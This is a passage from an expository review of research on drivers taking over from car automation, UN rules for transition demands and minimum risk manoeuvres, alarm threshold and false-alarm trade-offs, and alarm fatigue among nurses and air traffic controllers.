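Drivers who took over from automation reached two to three times the acceleration of those who had been driving all along. Three people in the 5-second group made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups only a minority looked over their shoulder before moving into the middle lane. That lane was always empty in the simulator, but on a real motorway not looking might have caused a second crash.

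The difference in acceleration between the two warnings was not statistically significant, so it does not establish Gold and colleagues' conclusion that drivers with a shorter warning react faster but generally worse. The contrast with manual driving is much clearer. Drivers who took over with a 7-second warning had more time left after their first input than manual drivers who were 5 seconds from the crash, yet their manoeuvres were about twice as violent. Only five manual drivers were in that condition, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The manual drivers probably manoeuvred more gently because they already knew what was around them.

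The meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia, which covered both the timing and the quality of takeovers, supports this explanation. Drivers performed worse if they had been doing another task, especially one that made the same demands on them as driving. In Zhang's meta-analysis, a visual task that left the hands free delayed the first input by only about 0.3 seconds. A distracted driver can therefore take over almost as quickly as an attentive one and still drive badly afterwards. Weaver and DeLucia also found no effect on performance from the displays researchers had tried for informing drivers during the takeover, so designers cannot yet rely on better displays to make up for lost awareness.

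For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers in 99 car models, along with data on speed, steering and braking. The cars had level 2 systems, so the drivers usually intervened without a takeover request. Wang and Zhou excluded clips in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, which left 6,206.

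Wang and Zhou's main measure is time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that is 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 8 seconds. In 2,031 of the clips, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. For these clips, they compared the lowest time-to-collision in the five seconds before disengagement with the lowest in the five seconds after it. The lowest value was smaller after disengagement in 78.5 per cent of cases.

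Drivers tend to intervene because the gap is closing, and a closing gap keeps reducing the time-to-collision until someone brakes hard enough. In the example, if neither car changes speed, the gap after one second is 35 metres and the time-to-collision is 7 seconds. The time-to-collision starts to rise only when the car behind decelerates, relative to the one ahead, at more than the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, here about 0.6 metres per second squared. Because brakes take a moment to work, a driver who brakes promptly and correctly will still record the lowest value after taking over, so that low value does not by itself show that taking over made things worse. The clips also cannot show what would have happened if the system had stayed on, as Wang and Zhou acknowledge.

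A smaller time-to-collision is not necessarily dangerous either. In takeovers where the gap was closing, the median of the lowest times-to-collision fell from 12.8 seconds before disengagement to 8.7 seconds after it, which is still comfortable. The collection did include emergencies. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 clips selected for signs of danger, and 323 of them showed the car closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 40 per cent of those 323, the time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after the driver took over. Because the clips were chosen for their severity, that percentage doesn't show how common such emergencies are.

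The study does show that a disengagement log is a poor record of when a driver regained control. In 65.6 per cent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, usually by a fraction of a second. The danger often continued after the handover. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as over once the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead, or had regained its earlier time-to-collision, for at least a second. By that standard, the median conflict in the 2,031 cases ended 2.1 seconds after disengagement, and about a quarter were still unresolved after 5 seconds.

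A test of human takeover should therefore keep recording until the hazard has passed. It should report the time of the first input, the smallest safety margin, and any new danger the person created, such as by moving into an occupied lane.

### What the car does if nobody responds

Some drivers will be asleep, ill or absorbed in something else, however long the warning. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers such cases in automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency describes them in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* as among the first systems on sale that let a driver safely hand over control. The first version of the regulation, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The text in force since January 2023 allows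 up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself when it makes an emergency stop for an unresponsive driver.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car has to keep driving after it issues one, on the following schedule.

| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and shut off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens |
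| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the warning and, if still moving, add vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds.

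Under Regulation 157, when an event is known in advance, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. If the car keeps travelling at 130 km/h for 10 seconds after the demand, it covers 361 metres, and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 163, so the demand must come at least 524 metres before the event. For something unexpected, such as a fallen load, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It must also be able to brake as hard as necessary when a collision is imminent, and to stop by itself for a blocked lane, such as the one with a crash that drivers had to deal with in Gold's experiment.

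The 10-second limit therefore differs from the time budgets in the experiments, because a driver who exceeds it normally ends up in a stationary car instead of a crash. Suppose, as in the previous section, that 2.3 per cent of drivers have not taken over within 10 seconds. If only the driver can prevent a crash, 1,000 requests will lead to about 23 crashes. If the car also stops safely in 99 out of 100 of those cases, the number falls to about 0.23. Doubling the share of slow drivers would add about 23 crashes to the first system and about 0.23 to the second. The 99 per cent is an assumption, but the comparison shows why a designer may gain more from a dependable way to stop than from speeding up the driver. Most of the evidence in a safety case must then concern the car.

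If the driver responds to a demand only by taking hold of the wheel, the regulation requires the system to confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver holding the wheel can also switch it off by steering, braking or accelerating. These checks show at most that the driver is paying attention. In the experiment by Kuehn and colleagues, the most distracted drivers typically looked back at the road several seconds before they checked the mirror and the speedometer. The regulation also forbids the car to switch off automatic emergency braking when it hands over control, so the driver still has some protection in the seconds when, as Wang and Zhou found, gaps often continue to close.

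Newer rules still require the car to act if a person does not respond. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them is Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. It relies less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in use. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security software supplier AUTOCRYPT, reports that a system that relies on a person as its fallback must bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition" if that person does not respond. Under the procedure in a United Nations notice (2026), Regulation 185 takes effect six months after the notice unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot apply before late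 December 2026.

During a fallback, a car that can't change lanes has to stop in its current lane, where another vehicle may hit it. The fault that led to the transition demand may also impair the stop, and Regulation 157 allows for the possibility that a car may no longer meet all of the regulation's requirements after a severe failure. The 10-second countdown doesn't help with a silent failure, because the car never issues the transition demand that would start it.

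## Setting an alarm threshold and predicting how people respond to it

If a car's sensors fail to recognise a hazard, the car does not issue a takeover request. Designers can reduce these silent failures by making the detector more sensitive, but it will raise more false alarms, and people who have heard many false alarms may ignore a real one. To choose the setting, designers therefore need to predict how people will respond to the alarms as well as measure how the detector performs.

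### How many of the alarms are true

A typical detector computes a score from its measurements and sounds an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The hit rate (H) is the share of dangerous events that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of harmless events that trigger it. The base rate (B) is the share of all events that are dangerous. A supervisor who hears an alarm needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms triggered by dangerous events.

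Bayes' rule gives the fourth number from the other three. Out of all events, a fraction B × H are dangerous and trigger the alarm, while a fraction (1 − B) × F are harmless and trigger it anyway, so:

PPV = B × H / (B × H + (1 − B) × F)

Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is dangerous and the detector catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are dangerous and 90 of those trigger the alarm. The number of false alarms depends on the false-alarm rate among the other 99,900.

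| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Harmless events outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. The share of alarms that are true rises with the base rate. If half of all events were dangerous, 95 per cent of the alarms from the detector in the first row would be true. A supplier who tests it on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases can truthfully report that figure, even though 98 per cent of the alarms in service will be false.

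The three rows describe three different detectors, each better than the last at distinguishing danger from normal conditions. Their sensitivities (d′) are about 2.9, 3.6 and 4.4. A designer who has only the first detector can raise its threshold to reduce false alarms, but this also reduces hits.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

How far to raise the threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability of danger, given the detector's score. Sounding the alarm carries an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and staying silent carries an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. If the person always responds, the alarm is worth sounding when:

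p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should sound whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. Most of its alarms may then be false even though the designer has set the threshold correctly.

Weather forecasters use an equivalent rule, which is the starting point of *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004). If protection costs C and an unprotected person loses L in a storm, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of a storm, p, exceeds C/L. The two rules agree because a miss costs L − C more than protection would have.

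The next table applies the rule to the first detector at three thresholds, assuming that the scores of dangerous and harmless events follow two bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Share of alarms that are true | The setting is best if a miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.8% | 590 false alarms |
| 1% | 73% | 6.8% | 80 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 43% | 30% | 9 false alarms |

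The rule still works when people ignore some alarms. If they respond to a fixed 60 per cent of alarms whatever the designer does, the harm prevented and the disruption from needless responses shrink by the same proportion, so the best threshold doesn't change. The rule fails when each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to later ones, because a false alarm then does harm through the true alarms people ignore as well as through the interruption. A designer could count that extra harm when setting the threshold, but only after finding out how much one false alarm weakens later responses and how long the effect lasts.

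Several models include this effect. Roulston and Smith let the share of people who comply depend on the warning threshold, and found that forecasters who take this into account can choose a more valuable threshold. Paté‐Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, included people's memory of earlier alerts and weighed false alerts against lead time. An earlier warning leaves more time to act but usually rests on weaker evidence, so the long warnings discussed in the previous section may bring more false alerts. In *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, a model of flood warnings, trust rises and falls with the system's recent successes and failures, and additional false alarms lead to less preparation and more damage. Each model's recommended threshold depends on how quickly people are assumed to lose trust, and the actual rate can be learned only by observing real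 people.

### What false alarms do to later responses

For his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the threat and later renewed it. The renewed threat produced a weaker fear reaction. Fear is an indirect measure, since a calm person can still take the right action. But according to *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre, public warnings also become less effective over time at prompting people to act in advance when the hazard has a high proportion of false alarms.

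Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants received advice on whether to salt roads before a cold night. In the standard condition, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64 per cent) were false alarms, and in another condition 38 of 56 were (68 per cent). With the extra false alarms, participants trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made economically worse decisions. The researchers called the effect moderate, even though the two false-alarm rates were close. But participants in the second condition also received more warnings, and may have tired of how many there were as much as how often they were wrong.

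*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) compared alarms that differed much more. 138 students worked on demanding computer tasks while responding to alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, the journal article on the research, says each alarm combined a coloured light with a cockpit sound. About 90 per cent of the students responded to roughly the same proportion of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10 per cent responded to nearly all or nearly none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates modestly.

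Probability matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. If three in four alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75 per cent of the time, while a person who matches probabilities by responding to a random three in four is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that fewer people match their response rate to the alarm's reliability than the averages suggest. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm flagged containers that might be faulty, and they could not check whether the alarm was right. The alarm had the same hit rate (80 per cent) and false-alarm rate (40 per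 cent) for everyone, but the researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were true. After a practice session, they told participants how often the alarm was right.

By the second half of the experiment, participants responded to about 16 per cent of alarms when 10 per cent were true, and to almost all when 70 per cent or more were true. On average, they responded at roughly the rate at which alarms were true, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 participants for whom at most half of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to practically all. A 50 per cent response rate in a team may therefore mean that everybody responds half the time or that half the team never responds, and the difference matters to someone who relies on one particular supervisor.

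Manzey and colleagues consider it rational to ignore alarms when most are false and nobody can check them, because ignoring them all produces the largest number of correct decisions and frees time for other work. Participants whose alarms were mostly true did complete fewer orders. But the experiment penalised a miss and a needless repair equally. If a miss were 99 times as harmful, responding would be the better choice whenever more than 1 alarm in 100 was true, and most of the people who ignored their alarms would have been wrong to do so. For such cases, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots must for collision-avoidance alerts. They did not test whether people obey such a requirement after many false alarms.

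These response rates can change which threshold is best. Suppose people respond to alarms at a rate equal to the share that are true. With the detector in the second table, the loosest setting catches 90 per cent of dangerous events, but people respond to only 1.8 per cent of the alarms and so prevent 1.6 per cent of the harm. The middle setting prevents 4.9 per cent of the harm, and the strictest prevents 13 per cent even though it detects fewer than half of the dangerous events.

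That result depends on an extrapolation, because none of these experiments used an alarm that was true less than 10 per cent of the time. If response rates never fell below the 16 per cent that Manzey and colleagues observed, each of the three settings would prevent 12 to 14 per cent of the harm. A designer working with rare dangers therefore has to measure how people respond to an alarm that is almost always false.

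### Acting on the alarm and trusting the silence

An alarm system also changes what people do while it is silent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students did a simulated production task with a warning light of varying reliability. The students partly adjusted to the light's reliability, but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment, especially when the warning appeared as part of the information they were judging. Meyer suggested that people trust a warning system in two ways, and developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent.

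In theory, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences in which there is no danger. When danger is rare, the negative predictive value is almost always high. It is 99.99 per cent for the first detector at its loosest setting, and would be 99.9 per cent for a detector that never sounded. So a supervisor who relaxes because silence has nearly always been safe has learned very little about how many dangers the detector would catch.

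*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the damage done by false alarms and misses. The 32 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the participant had to press a key. Some participants had no help, and others had a spoken alarm that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

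| Alarm | Failures announced | False alarms | Average response time to failures | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

People with the false-alarm-prone system detected failures more slowly and less accurately than people with no alarm, apparently because they double-checked the gauge each time the alarm sounded. Misses did not harm compliance, since people responded to the miss-prone system's few alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect system. Misses did reduce reliance, because people with the miss-prone system watched the gauge more and controlled the target less well.

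False alarms also appeared to reduce reliance. Before any alarm had sounded in a trial, people with the false-alarm-prone system controlled the target worse than people with the perfect one, although neither system ever missed a failure. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are noticeable enough to damage trust in the whole system.

The conclusion that false alarms do more damage than misses fits this experiment, but the experiment had only seven or eight people in each group, and all of them could read a gauge to find failures the alarm missed. A supervisor with no other source of information could not find those failures and would be worse off with the miss-prone system.

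Other experiments do not show the same loss of reliance. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants almost never intervened while the alarm was silent, as long as silence usually meant that conditions were safe, however many false alarms they had heard. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots complied less with traffic alerts as the alerts became more prone to false alarms, but performed better on a task that resembled flying. Whether false alarms take attention from other work probably depends on whether people investigate or ignore them.

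### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Laboratory participants have little at stake, so evidence from professionals is valuable. The best-known study of professionals found no cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers, whose software alerts them when two aircraft are about to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar and alert data for 495 such alerts, 45 per cent of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on the same research, also reports that centres with more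 false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close.

This is good evidence that a high false-alarm rate does not always lead to neglect. Unlike the students in the chemical plant, controllers watch the traffic themselves and often know whether an alert is true before they hear it. Their alerts were also fairly reliable by the standards of the experiments, since more than half were true. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Getty and others in which people responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were true, and clearly more slowly when only 25 per cent were. The controllers' behaviour is consistent with that result, but does not show how they would respond if only 2 per cent of alerts were true.

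Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings at en-route air traffic control centres were nuisances. They based the estimate on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded, so it could include alerts about real conflicts that controllers had already dealt with. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system and judged 313 of them false. The system had produced only two true alerts in 11 months, far too few to show whether controllers had begun to neglect them. The cry-wolf effect should be strongest where nearly all alerts are false, but operational records are least informative there because they contain so few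 true alerts.

### Graded alarms and alarms that people can check

Designers can also give people more information than a single alarm does by using a graded alarm, which has different signals for different probabilities of danger, such as red for a likely fault and yellow for a possible one. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this with 44 students in the same simulated plant. Out of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and 68 triggered a signal. The three alarm systems they compared differed only in how they divided those 68 signals.

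| System | Signals, with the share that were true | Signals people responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 68 red (43%) | 38 |
| Red and yellow | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow |
| Red, amber and yellow | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow |

Graded signals reduced the number of wrong decisions, and three colours worked better than two. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers that people missed did not change significantly, which is disappointing for systems where misses are the main danger.

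People with three colours treated yellow almost as if it meant that all was well. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspect that a single alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well. An alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases would sound 34 times, and about 23 of those alarms (68 per cent) would be true. Participants in the earlier experiment responded to nearly every alarm when 70 per cent were true, so people might repair almost all 23 faulty containers. The original red-only alarm detects 29 faulty containers, but people responded to just over half of its signals. They probably repaired about 16, so a detector that misses more faults can still lead to more repairs if people trust it.

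This solution works only when danger is fairly common. If 1 event in 1,000 is dangerous, the first detector in this section would have to miss almost four in five dangerous events for 68 per cent of its alarms to be true. Reducing the misses without overwhelming people with false alarms would require a better detector or a quick way for people to check each alarm.

Manzey and colleagues tested the second option in three further experiments. In one, 80 students could open an image of the container that always showed whether it was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, and they could not work on their other task during that time. Participants ignored almost no alarms. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, they checked nearly all of them and decided correctly 98 per cent of the time. They did worse when 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were true (82 and 87 per cent correct), because they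 often trusted the alarm and skipped the check.

Checking took time from other work. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, participants completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the experiment without a checking option. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds reduced its use only slightly. Adding a third task had a much larger effect. Participants then ignored most alarms instead of checking them if only 10 per cent were true, but they still checked most alarms when 30 per cent were true.

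The image in these experiments was always conclusive, but the evidence available to a real supervisor may be ambiguous. Participants could also take as long as they needed with each container. An operator whose tank will take half an hour to overheat can spend eight seconds checking whether an alarm is genuine, but a driver who has five seconds to avoid a crash cannot check a takeover request for that long.

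## Measuring and reducing alarm load in hospitals and control rooms

Nurses hear unnecessary alarms for years, whereas people in the laboratory heard false alarms for only a session. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the heartbeat looks abnormal. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing. The official investigation named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause. To learn how often this happens, researchers need to know how many alarms sound, how many of them matter and how long people take to respond.

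### Counting the alarms that matter

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms amounted to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Two hospitals with identical monitors could therefore report alarm loads that differ almost sevenfold if only one of them counted the silent messages.

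Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms, using all the recorded heart signals, and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. The movement of brushing one's teeth can set off the alarm for a stopped heart. Even the true alarms seldom called for treatment. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be deadly, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to treat.

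Hospital researchers therefore prefer to count actionable alarms, which correctly report a condition and need a response. The actionable share can be much lower than the positive predictive value, because a true alarm may need no response.

Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, gathered 24 observational studies and found that the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1 per cent to 36 per cent. It was 20 to 36 per cent on adult wards, under 1 to 26 per cent in adult intensive care, 3 to 13 per cent in children's intensive care, and 1 per cent in the only study of a children's ward. The results varied partly because the patients differed and partly because researchers defined "actionable" differently and often relied on one person's judgement. Only four of the 24 studies had a clear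 definition and two independent reviewers, at least one of them a clinician and neither caring for the patient at the time. A hospital that wants a defensible figure for its own alarms should meet the same conditions.

### Filming nurses' responses

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) timed nurses' responses to alarms by filming 36 nurses caring for 40 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, for 210 hours in total. Half the children were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward. Up to six small cameras in each room recorded the monitor, the child, and every door and window through which staff could look in. The researchers matched the video to the monitor's time stamps to see whether anyone was in the room when an alarm sounded, what the child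 needed and when the nurse came.

After a training period, a research assistant classified each alarm and a physician checked the classification. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was valid and led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or if it should have but staff missed or misread it. Without that last condition, an alarm for an emergency that everybody missed would count as unnecessary.

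The monitors raised 5,070 alarms, including 2,445 about a clinical condition. Of these clinical alarms, 87.1 per cent of those in intensive care and 99.0 per cent of those on the ward were non-actionable. Three quarters of the clinical alarms in intensive care were valid, so false readings caused only a minority of the non-actionable alarms there.

The researchers timed how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. Half the responses took longer than 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. To look for alarm fatigue, they counted the non-actionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours.

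| Non-actionable alarms in previous 2 hours | Responses timed | 50% came within | 75% came within | 90% came within | Modelled response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 18.6 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 22.5 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 32.0 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 25.0 min | 7.7 min |
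| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 44.6 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 63.8 min | 15.6 min |

Responses in intensive care slowed at every point in the distribution. On the ward, the median response time was lowest after 80 or more unnecessary alarms, but the time by which three quarters of responses had come rose from 18 to 58 minutes. The modelled time, based on a smooth curve fitted to all the responses, doubled on the ward and does not show this difference. As with car drivers, the median does not reflect the slowest responses.

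The results for the two busiest groups are uncertain because their 85 responses probably involved very few children. The researchers chose 80 alarms as a level that only about one patient in 20 reached. Nurses knew they were on camera, although only four of the 36 said it made them respond faster. The sample was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the children's illnesses. The researchers called their finding "consistent with alarm fatigue", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

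### Other explanations for a slow response

Nurses may respond slowly after many unnecessary alarms without having lost attention. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be kicking at a loose sensor, and a nurse who has just checked that child has good reason to finish another task before going back. The nurse may also be busy with a sicker patient, or may judge from the type of alarm that it can wait. The cameras could rule out cases where a nurse seemed slow to arrive only because the nurse was already in the room, but the cameras could not record what the nurse knew about the child or was doing outside the room.

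A larger study by the same group could test some of these explanations. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that the researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, about 0.4 per cent. The median response time, adjusted for the features in the next table and others, was 10.4 minutes.

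| Feature | Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm, 1.2 min | Any other, 10.4 min |
| Nurse's patients | One, 3.5 min | More than two, 10.6 min |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year, 4.4 min | A year or more, 8.8 min |
| Child's earlier alarms | Some had needed intervention, 5.5 min | None had, 10.7 min |
| Child's family | Absent, 6.3 min | In the room, 11.7 min |
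| Child's medical team | Complex care service, 5.3 min | Other, 11.1 min |

The larger study, which could adjust for more alternative explanations, found no association between response time and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. That association was the main finding of the 2015 study, and it may have come from workload or from differences between the children.

Most of the patterns in the table look like good judgement. Nurses hurried to the alarms most likely to signal a deadly problem and to children who had recently needed help, and took longer when a parent was there to alert staff. Healio quotes the researchers' theory that nurses use rules of thumb to estimate the chance that an alarm is life-threatening. The workload result is harder to interpret. A nurse with one patient has more time to respond, but hospitals assign a nurse to one patient when that patient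 is very ill, which is another reason to hurry.

The best evidence of nurses' good judgement is a report from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that they responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. If that is right, a ward can have a median response time of ten minutes and still be fairly safe. But the average comes from at most 50 alarms, and response speed may have affected which alarms counted as actionable. A nurse who arrives within a minute may find a child still short of oxygen and treat them, which makes the alarm actionable. If the nurse arrives ten minutes later, the child may have recovered, and the alarm may not count. Reviewers can correct for this by asking what should have happened, as they did in the 2015 study, but the correction depends on their opinion.

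The larger study also does not rule out alarm fatigue. It tested the effect of alarms from the previous two hours, but nurses learn over months how often alarms need action. A nurse who already knows that 99 alarms in 100 need no action learns little from another 50 in one afternoon. Experienced nurses responded more slowly, which fits this explanation, but they may also be better at telling which alarms can wait. Response times also lengthened slightly with each hour of the shift, which suggests ordinary tiredness or accumulated work.

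Studies of adults are just as hard to interpret. Only two of the 24 studies in the review by Paine and colleagues related alarm load to response time. In the one that did not come from Philadelphia, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to the quarter with the fewest. Response time did not depend on how many of the alarms were false. A nurse who is simply busy would respond this way, since a true alarm takes at least as long to handle as a false one.

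*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports how long staff in three Swedish emergency departments took to confirm 396,011 alarms. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. Every 128 additional alarms per hour added one second to the high-severity median, while every 4.8 additional alarms per hour added one second to the low-severity median. The two urban departments averaged an alarm every 30 seconds. If that load doubled and the trend continued, the high-severity median would rise by about one second and the low-severity median by about 25 seconds. Staff under pressure apparently let low-severity alarms wait. Confirming an alarm is much easier than going to the bedside, so these times can't be compared with the response times in Philadelphia, which were measured in minutes.

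### What fewer alarms achieve

Hospitals could test the fatigue explanation by reducing alarms on randomly chosen wards and then timing how quickly nurses respond, but they have rarely done so. Paine and colleagues found eight intervention studies. All of them measured whether the number of alarms fell, but only five measured harm to patients.

Reducing the number of alarms does not necessarily make the remaining ones more believable. If 1 alarm in 100 is actionable, as on the Philadelphia ward, removing half of the unnecessary ones raises the actionable share from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. To reach 39 per cent, the share at which people still responded quickly in the experiment by Getty and others, the ward would have to remove about 98 per cent of its unnecessary alarms, and the intensive-care unit about 77 per cent. A smaller reduction still saves nurses time, which should help if the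 problem is workload, but it gives them little reason to trust the remaining alarms.

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to widen the limits that trigger them. In a randomised trial in a recovery room, described by Paine and colleagues, the alarm for low blood oxygen sounded at 85 per cent instead of the usual 90. There were 61 per cent fewer alarms, but patients fared worse, with 6 per cent having low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2 per cent under the usual limit. Some of the alarms between 85 and 90 per cent had evidently been prompting nurses to act early.

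*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review of intensive-care studies, includes a non-randomised American study in which adjusting the heart-rate and breathing alarm limits by 15 per cent cut non-actionable alarms by 43 per cent without compromising patients' safety. However, in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) tried new default settings along with training in one intensive-care unit and concluded that the combination was not enough to improve alarm fatigue.

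A delay before the alarm sounds gives brief disturbances time to pass. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of these. On a ward where the median response takes ten minutes, an extra 30 seconds makes little difference. But for the few alarms that nurses answer within a minute, which matter most, it could lengthen the response by half. In the recovery-room data, a hypothetical 15-second delay removed about as many alarms as the lower limit did, but it would have postponed the detection of sudden, severe falls in oxygen.

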